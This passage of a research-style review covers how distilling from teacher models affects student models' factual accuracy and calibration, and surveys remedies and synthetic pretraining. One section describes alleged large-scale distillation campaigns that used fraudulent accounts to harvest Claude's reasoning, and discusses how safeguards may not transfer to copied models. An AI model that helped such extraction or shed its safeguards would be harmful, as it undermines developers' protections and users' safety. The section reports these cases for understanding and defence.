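Many factual questions can't be answered by reasoning alone. If a student model never learned where a minor poet was born, it can write "Wait, maybe it was Leeds" and compare Leeds with London for a page. This may make its answer look well considered, but it won't supply the missing fact.

Early reports on reasoning models gave conflicting results on factual accuracy. DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for V3, the chat model built on the same base. But OpenAI's system card for o3 (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

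*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucination depends a lot on how a model was trained. Models given supervised training on worked examples and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers, as R1 was, generally hallucinated less than comparable models without this sequence. Models that had only the supervised training, such as R1's students, hallucinated more, and so did models that went straight to reinforcement learning.

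The researchers describe two faults that contribute to these errors. A model may make several attempts that look different but rest on the same mistake, so its apparent double-checking adds nothing, or it may give a final answer that doesn't match its reasoning. They also found that where hallucination increased, the model's uncertainty was usually a poorer guide to whether it was right. This finding is the closest thing to a direct test of how copying a reasoning teacher changes a student's calibration.

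Yao and colleagues compared models that various developers had already released, which differ in more than their training stages. A cleaner experiment would train one base model in each way on the same questions. But the finding fits the argument about better-informed teachers, since R1 has far more knowledge than a 7B student. For facts, traces don't seem to solve the Berkeley problem, and they may make it harder to notice because the student's guesses now come with reasons.

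### The copying campaigns of 2026

Some commercial developers seem to value traces highly, given how hard they have allegedly worked to get them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

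In a June letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the conversations between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had named seven laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic said Alibaba had turned some of these exchanges into fine-tuning data for its Qwen models. The two periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

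US agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six firms of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that DeepSeek used such text to train R1, which would mean that the teacher in most of the experiments above was itself trained partly on other models' outputs.

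Few of the accused companies have responded publicly. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers addressed an earlier suspicion that they had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. They wrote that they had not done so deliberately, though web pages in the pretraining data contained some of those outputs.

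The fullest Chinese rebuttal comes from an outside expert rather than the government. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the accusations a product of "technological hegemony anxiety" and an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and says the whole industry uses distillation. The last point is true, as Anthropic's post concedes, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later named seven laboratories, including SenseTime.

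### How much text, and how much ability

The Berkeley group's largest training set had 150 million tokens. Anthropic counts exchanges, so the comparison in the table is based on the assumption that Claude wrote 1,000 tokens in each.

| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Multiple of the Berkeley set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | 150 million | 1 |
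| Moonshot (February report) | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 23 |
| MiniMax (February report) | 13 million | 13 billion | 87 |
| Alibaba (May to July) | 151 million | 151 billion | about 1,000 |

The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. Long coding sessions would raise the totals, but not every exchange became training text, which would lower them. In some of DeepSeek's exchanges, Claude graded answers for use in reinforcement learning. Infobae also reports a claim that Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies.

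We couldn't tell how much ability the companies copied even from exact totals. The Berkeley students gained little on benchmarks from 150 million tokens of general conversation, while Hu, Lu and colleagues got a large improvement in mathematics from about a tenth of that. The content of the text matters more than the amount. The alleged campaigns resemble targeted imitation much more than they resemble ShareGPT, so it is plausible that they worked.

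The campaigns don't show how well training on Claude's text works. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the text and compare the two, and only the accused companies could do it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. The accused companies also run their own reinforcement learning, so a strong new Qwen or Kimi model isn't by itself evidence of copying. If the accusations are accurate, the campaigns do show that several competent developers expected Claude's text to be worth a great deal of money and trouble. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusations, since it competes with these companies and used the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on chips.

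Anthropic's defences also rest on the belief that reasoning traces are valuable. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers. In October, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that 10 to 100 times less reasoning text was harvested than before.

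These are the company's early estimates, and they can only cover copying that it detects. Even after a 99% cut, about 1.5 million of the 151 million exchanges would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Their usefulness for training would depend on whether they include any reasoning traces.

### Whether safeguards transfer

US companies build safeguards into their models against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. In February, Anthropic warned that models built by illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards." The Berkeley student models, however, seem to have copied ChatGPT's refusals.

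Both can be right, because a student learns refusals only if the training text contains them. The Berkeley data came from the public's conversations with ChatGPT and included some requests that ChatGPT declined. A developer who sends Claude millions of programming tasks will collect very few refusals and can delete those before training. Some safeguards are also outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and staff who close accounts, so a student can't learn them from Claude's text.

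The developer's intentions probably matter more than the method. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. If that is true, DeepSeek was using distillation to add restrictions, though different ones from those Anthropic has in mind. The February post reports no safety test of a distilled model, so its warning is a prediction. The October announcement is more cautious, describing a risk that developers will copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". A student model could fit that description even if it kept some of Claude's refusals, provided its ability to write exploits grew faster than its tendency to refuse.

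## Training methods that reduce confident errors

The most direct way to reduce a student model's confident errors is to change the answers it trains on. Other methods are to reward accuracy, have the student write its own training text, or supply the missing facts.

None of the experiments on these remedies trained a student model on answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Most used human-written answers or the student's own. Human-written answers cause a similar problem, though, because people also know things that a base model doesn't.

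### Editing the training answers

Becker and colleagues compared four ways of limiting training answers to the base model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 crowd-sourced prompts and answers, then on versions of the same data that each method had altered.

For prompts that call for factual knowledge, FLAME replaces the human answers in the training data with the base model's own. GPT-4o mini first identifies these prompts, and the base model then answers each one after seeing up to five similar training examples. Other prompts, such as requests to summarise a text, keep their original answers. The base model can't supply facts it never learned, but its answers can include false claims, and FLAME doesn't check for them.

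UNIT-cut, which Wu, Ni and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the human answer into claims, estimates each claim's probability in context under the base model, and deletes those below a threshold. The method needs little computation, but a familiar fact may get a low probability because its phrasing is unusual.

Becker and colleagues designed the other two methods. Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-check to FLAME:

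1. The base model writes an answer and then expands it.
2. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into claims and compares each with five passages from Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o mini writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few remain.

Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims. It keeps any that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
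2. For every other claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice.
3. GPT-5 mini marks each of the ten replies as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims and leaves the rest of the answer as it was, or substitutes a refusal if too little remains.

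One human answer, for instance, correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite deleted that sentence because all ten of Qwen's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Across the dataset, Recall Rewrite removed about a fifth of the claims that needed factual knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

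Each student then wrote biographies of 500 people, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia. The figures for false claims in the table are estimates based on the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
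| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't help. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and hardly any true ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims, but also half of the true ones.

The 42-point rise in FActScore, from 34.1 to 76.4, overstates the improvement because the metric counts refusals as fully supported. A fairer comparison uses the 248 people both students wrote about. The student trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, or 49% true. The Recall Rewrite student averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, or 56% true, an improvement of about 8 points before rounding.

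Most of the refusals were justified. The other student wrote about 248 of the 252 people, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won *The Voice*. The results were more mixed on a second test, which covered 500 varied subjects. The Recall Rewrite student refused 55 times on that test, including on the blood thinner Lovenox. The other student made 21 claims about Lovenox, and all were true.

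Much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut seems to come from the refusals in its training data. With the same filter but only 100 refusals instead of 302, the student refused to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were true, slightly less than with UNIT-cut.

### Varying only the share of known facts

The four methods differ in several ways, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets were meant to differ only in their share of known facts. All three kept claims that need no factual knowledge.

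| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals on 500 biographies | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three student models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first often refused in use. Refusals may therefore work best when the other training answers contain only facts the base model learned in pretraining. Otherwise, some answers confidently state facts the model hasn't learned while others are refusals, so the student can't easily learn when to refuse.

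Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the researchers couldn't keep the number of claims per answer constant. The sets with more unknown claims had shorter answers, which should have helped them because shorter answers tend to be more accurate, but they still did worse. The test covers only one model and one dataset.

With Recall Rewrite, the student declined 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44%, but more of its refusals were to questions it should have answered. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. GPT-5 mini had replaced some training answers to such requests with refusals, including the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" The average score on four general tests fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

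### Teaching a student to abstain

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, directly trains a model to refuse. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, the developer finds the training questions that the model answers incorrectly, then fine-tunes the model to respond to them with a refusal, such as "I don't know".

A developer can replace GPT-4's answer with "I don't know" in the training data when the student model can't recall the fact, such as a minor poet's birthplace. The replacements depend on what the student knows, so a different student would need different labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S with similar "I don't know" labels, which removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

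Training a model on too many abstentions can make it less accurate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two small models lost significant accuracy when a random 30% of their training answers were abstentions. The researchers guess that 10% to 20% would work better, or 20% to 30% if developers use abstentions for questions the model gets wrong, but they didn't test these figures.

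A learned refusal may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half did not. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so the training had not produced a general habit of caution. As a practical fix, they recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation.

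Researchers have since refined R-Tuning by choosing or weighting the training examples more carefully. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention still transfers poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken it. Developers may therefore have to repeat abstention training after each update.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decline unanswerable questions and then clarify. Training a three-billion-parameter model for 100 steps took about 20 GPU-hours, slightly less than fine-tuning Alpaca. But a model could learn to decline questions that nobody can answer, such as those with false premises, and still invent answers when it doesn't know a fact that others do, such as a poet's birthplace.

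### Preferring the more accurate answer

Fine-tuning on finished answers gives a student model examples to copy, and preference training also gives it examples to avoid. Developers usually get the preferences from people or judge models, and both often miss factual errors. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) got preferences from an automatic fact-checker instead.

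"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" used Llama-1 7B to write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a small Llama model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The biographies of each person were then compared in up to 45 pairs, and the one in each pair with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer. Checking by hand would have been expensive, since an earlier project had paid about $2,000 to check 505 biographies.

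The researchers then used direct preference optimisation. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other answer. The reference model $q_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one. If the preferences come from a fact-checker, training on this loss pushes the model away from answers with more errors, which the imitation loss can't do.

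A second version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. The table shows results for Llama-2 7B on 59 people who weren't in the training data.

| Llama-2 7B | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
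| Preferences from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Preferences from model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

After training with Wikipedia checks, the model made fewer errors and gave more correct information. It can't have learned new facts about the 59 people from biographies of others, so it must have become better at selecting from the information it already had. Human raters found that the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as in the automatic score. The training also made Llama-1's answers less conversational, according to GPT-4, in 77.5% of 40 comparisons.

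All the people in the test were well known and had Wikipedia pages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how such a model handles obscure names, for which its samples may contain no correct answer to prefer.

### Text the model already treats as true

Training a model on familiar text may work better than training it on accurate text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the two in chat models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2 families, each with about seven billion parameters. The accurate text came from Wikipedia. For the familiar text, each model wrote ten answers about every subject, and the researchers filtered the claims in those answers in two ways.

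One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations as the model processes it. The researchers trained the biography probes on material about 250 other people. They also limited every version of a training text to the same number of claims, so that length couldn't explain differences between the versions.

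| Share of true claims in biographies | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own text, claims that the probe rates as true | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Training on the text selected by the probe gave the best results, even though that text was less accurate than the text checked against Wikipedia. The researchers think that models hallucinate less after training on claims that match their internal knowledge. But the claims that only the probe accepted were less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported. So some of the gain may come from models learning to make vaguer statements, which are easier to get right.

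The models also wrote much less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the number of true claims fell from roughly 19 to 8. Mistral declined to write 29% of the biographies. Keeping claims at random produced half of its improvement, so brevity evidently contributed too.

This is consistent with FLAME's failure in the Qwen experiment. FLAME also trained a model on its own text, but kept every claim. Removing the doubtful claims seems to matter more than their source.

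### Letting the teacher mark the student's answers

In imitation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token of it. Agarwal and colleagues developed an early version. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an AI company, tests a simple form that reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{q_\theta(y_t\mid x,\;y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,\;y_{<t})}\right]$$

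where $y$ is the student's own answer, and $q_\theta$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. This quantity is called the reverse KL divergence. A token raises it when the student gave that token more probability than the teacher would have. The student therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it tends to make, which ordinary imitation doesn't provide. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so it doesn't work with a closed model that returns only answers.

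On-policy distillation is efficient for reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen team figures in which distillation from larger Qwen3 models raised a student's score on the AIME 2024 maths contest from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. Thinking Machines Lab then used the method to raise the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, already trained on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, from 60% to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model, so it probably had few facts that the student lacked.

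The method is much less suited to facts the student lacks. Suppose the student gives London a probability of 20% as the minor poet's birthplace, and the teacher gives it 1%. When the student writes "London", that token adds $\ln(0.20/0.01)$, or about 3.0, and training makes London less likely. But the score doesn't show that the answer is Leeds. Training directly makes "Leeds" more likely only when the student writes it, which might be once in 25 attempts for a half-remembered fact and practically never for an unknown one. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point about company documents that a model has never seen, so it trains the model on them first. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking.

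The teacher's scores can also be wrong. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had student models answer each question 16 times and compared how teachers scored the right and wrong answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, teachers from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B favoured a wrong answer on 60% to 66% of prompts in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, and the largest teacher did worst. On maths, the figure was 35% to 39%. Each score is a sum over the whole answer, so length and wording may affect it, but a student trained on these scores would still get misleading feedback.

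### What happens to stated confidence

A teacher model that has the answer may express little doubt, and a student trained to match its probabilities may stop expressing doubt too. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which the teacher and student were both Qwen3-8B, but the teacher was also given help such as a worked solution. The model stated a confidence level with each answer to a set of science questions.

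| Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 points |
| On-policy distillation, first method (SDFT) | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 points |
| On-policy distillation, second method (SDPO) | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 points |
| Second method with corrected confidence | 77.0% | 80.3% | −3.3 points |

In Zhang and colleagues' study of on-policy distillation, stated confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed with both methods. The training left much of the overconfidence in place. This is more precise than their conclusion that on-policy distillation traps models in severe overconfidence.

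Their correction replaces the confidence figure in the training text with the student's actual success rate over several attempts at each training question. In the table, this nearly closed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. With another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a gap of 22.7 points remained.

These experiments don't cover a larger teacher with more knowledge than its student. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to test whether on-policy distillation makes a student as well calibrated as its teacher. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to this problem by having the student estimate how reliable its claims are before committing to an answer. A stronger teacher then corrects both the estimates and the answer.

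### Supplying the missing facts

None of these remedies is a good way to add knowledge. For that, Becker and colleagues recommend continued pretraining or retrieval.

Continued pretraining means training on more plain text, such as medical references or company documents, usually before the model learns to act as an assistant. Doing it afterwards can damage the assistant's behaviour. To limit the damage, Thinking Machines Lab mixed chat answers into the documents. Here too, answers from the larger, stronger Qwen3-32B preserved Qwen3-8B's chat skills less well than answers Qwen3-8B had written itself.

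With retrieval, the model searches a document collection and receives relevant passages along with the question, so it doesn't need to have stored the poet's birthplace if a passage gives it. But every answer requires a search, and the passages may be wrong or conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. One response, used in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, is to train the model with both helpful and misleading passages, and to make a refusal the target when neither the passages nor its own knowledge can answer the question. Becker and colleagues also cite evidence that removing training answers that depart from their passages makes a model more faithful to what it retrieves.

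### Errors removed, correct answers lost and cost

The remedies are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different models, tests and starting points. The percentages are changes in the numbers of false and true statements.

| Remedy and student | False | True | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIT-cut, Qwen 3 4B | −32% | 0% | Scoring each claim with the base model |
| Evidence Rewrite, Qwen 3 4B | −44% | −28% | Fact-checking the base model's answers |
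| Recall Rewrite, Qwen 3 4B | −78% | −49% | Ten test replies for each factual claim |
| "I don't know" labels, PaLM 2-S | −61% | −16% | Testing the student on every training question |
| Preferences from Wikipedia, Llama-2 7B | −61% | +40% | Several answers per prompt and a reference text |
| Own text chosen by a probe, Mistral 7B | −94% | −57% | Some labelled text to train the probe |

The last row excludes Mistral's refusals and counts only the biographies it wrote. The table omits on-policy distillation because the experiments on it measured reasoning and stated confidence, not factual recall.

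Preference training produced the best results, but in tests on the easiest subjects. OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published each stage of its training, provides some evidence that it helps on harder ones. The share of true claims in the model's biographies rose from 30.7% after its first fine-tuning to 51.8% after preference training and reinforcement learning. The number of true claims also rose slightly, although the model refused 229 of the 500 requests. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether editing the first-stage answers would add to such gains.

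If a false answer does much more harm than no answer, as with drug doses, losing some correct answers to abstention or Recall Rewrite is reasonable. For general use, UNIT-cut is probably a better first step because it kept nearly all the true claims.

The expense is modest in either case. Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in API fees for 3,468 answers. At that rate, applying it to Peng and colleagues' 52,000 GPT-4 answers would cost about $660, somewhat more than Stanford paid to generate the original Alpaca examples with text-davinci-003.

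## Using AI-generated data to train successor models

Most of the students described so far started from base models that had learned their facts from human writing. Some developers now also pretrain models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Gaps and errors in the text matter more at this stage, because a model learns most of its facts during pretraining.

### phi-4 and its teacher

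Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, was trained largely on synthetic data, with GPT-4o as the teacher model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset. Most begin with human-written material, such as a web page, a book excerpt or a piece of code, which a model turns into exercises, discussions or worked reasoning. Synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining tokens, web pages rewritten by a model made up 15%, and ordinary web pages made up another 15%. The rest was code, books, academic papers and similar material.

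The researchers argue that synthetic text can be easier to learn from than human writing. A person may open a maths solution with the final answer, having worked it out elsewhere, so a model trained on that solution has to predict the answer before seeing the steps. A model-written solution usually puts the steps first.

| Test | phi-3, 14B | phi-4, 14B | GPT-4o (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
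| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MMLU | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Arena-Hard (a judge model compares answers) | 45.8 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| SimpleQA, F-score | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

phi-4 beat its teacher at contest maths and graduate-level science. Memorised test questions probably don't explain this, because it also outscored much larger models on American maths contests from November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected the training data. On SimpleQA, though, it scored less than a tenth of what GPT-4o did and less than half of what phi-3 did. The judge model's scores on Arena-Hard, where student and teacher were almost level, gave no sign of this.

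Abdin and colleagues attribute part of the low SimpleQA score to refusals. Without special training, phi-4 almost never declined questions it couldn't answer, and would make up an answer when a user asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. The researchers therefore ran it several times on each question in a trivia set. They trained it on the correct answer for questions it usually got right, and on a refusal written by GPT-4o for those it usually got wrong. They also trained it to refuse impossible questions, such as when "Edgar Greenwood" crossed the Atlantic.

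SimpleQA's F-score can penalise this caution. In the researchers' example, a model gets 6 of 100 questions right and 94 wrong before training. After training, it gets 3 right and 3 wrong and refuses 94. Its F-score falls from 6 to about 5.7, although it makes 91 fewer errors. This is a good defence of phi-4's behaviour, but the scoring penalty accounts for only a few points of a 36-point gap. Abdin and colleagues estimate that small models can answer only 5% to 10% of SimpleQA's questions, and say that phi-4's size limits its factual knowledge.

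Their experiments suggest that the training text mattered too. They pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone and compared it with phi-3, a model of about the same size that was also trained on web text. The synthetic-only model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH and 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points. The researchers also saw more hallucinations in models trained only on synthetic data.

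Exercises and worked solutions mention few of the people and dates that appear in trivia tests. A student model can't learn the missing facts from this text, even if GPT-4o knows them. Abdin and colleagues kept ordinary web pages in the final mixture largely to improve the student's knowledge. They could perhaps have included more, since a model trained on a trial mixture with more web text and no rewrites scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA, with the same average across all tests.

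### gpt-oss and the effect of size

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with public parameters, are also much better at mathematics than at recalling facts, according to scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card includes results on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no tools | 92.1% | 95.8% |
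| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| SimpleQA, right | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| PersonQA, right | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 53.2% | 49.1% |

OpenAI has not disclosed enough about these models to use them as further evidence about synthetic data. It describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and doesn't state how much of it a model wrote.

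OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The results fit this explanation, since the smaller model nearly matched the larger one on AIME but answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Some of phi-4's weakness on SimpleQA would therefore probably have remained even with better training text.

A model with poor recall can still avoid confident errors. gpt-oss-20b attempted about 98% of the SimpleQA questions and got nearly all of them wrong, but phi-4 had learned to decline many that it couldn't answer.

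### Recipes from 2026

Synthetic text can contain many facts if the developer starts from documents that contain them. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes an unusually complete version of this approach. A frontier model, which the paper doesn't name, wrote training examples for two smaller helper models. The helpers then turned passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning traces and answers. Other steps added tasks such as arithmetic and editing. The resulting dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens.

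The researchers designed a fifth of the questions to draw a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the student models wouldn't learn to answer every question confidently. They trained a family of models called Baguettotron on this text alone, with no separate fine-tuning, and asked each model about 500 subjects from the collection. They then checked the answers claim by claim against the Wikipedia articles.

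| Model | Training tokens | True, among claims the article settles | True, among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | about 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Baguettotron 600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |

Baguettotron had an advantage here because it had trained on material about all 500 subjects. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 600 Wikipedia articles from outside the collection, using a larger Baguettotron with 13 billion parameters. It declined to answer about 67% of the new subjects, compared with 20% of the familiar ones. When it did answer, 62% of the claims that the article could confirm or refute were true, down from 82% on familiar subjects. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined only 7% of the time and still got 81% of such claims right. The model trained on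 SYNTH knows far fewer subjects, but it often declines to answer about those it doesn't know, which the Berkeley imitators weren't trained to do.

The researchers also trained a 600M model on SYNTH without the reasoning traces. Removing the traces hardly changed factual recall but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points. This agrees with the evidence from distilled reasoning models that traces pass on ways of working rather than facts.

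Larger developers mix AI-generated text with web pages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using Qwen3-30B to write questions from factual statements in Wikipedia articles. After NVIDIA trained a smaller, partly trained model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on these questions, its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. Scores on the original SimpleQA would be much lower, because the model would have to answer without a list of options.

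*AFCS* (2026) reports SimpleQA results in the original format for a method that builds synthetic text around individual facts. Training on 20 billion tokens of this text raised a 7B model's accuracy from 3.6% to 5.6% and a 32B model's from 5.9% to 9.1%. An ordinary rewriting method reached 4.0% and 7.1%. Organising the text around facts clearly helps, but the 32B model was more accurate before this training than the 7B model was after it.

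The source documents may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the final wording. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares continued training on 10 billion tokens of web pages with continued training on 10 billion tokens of question-and-answer rewrites of the same pages. The average scores were nearly equal. The original pages led to slightly higher scores on MMLU (37.6% against 37.0%) and grade-school maths (44.1% against 42.6%), so the developers used the originals.

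### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Developers usually choose the strongest teacher they can afford. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested that rule in pretraining by training 24 teachers, with between 0.7 and 8 billion parameters, on between 10 and 300 billion tokens. Each one then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which trained on 50 billion tokens of web text with the loss

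$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

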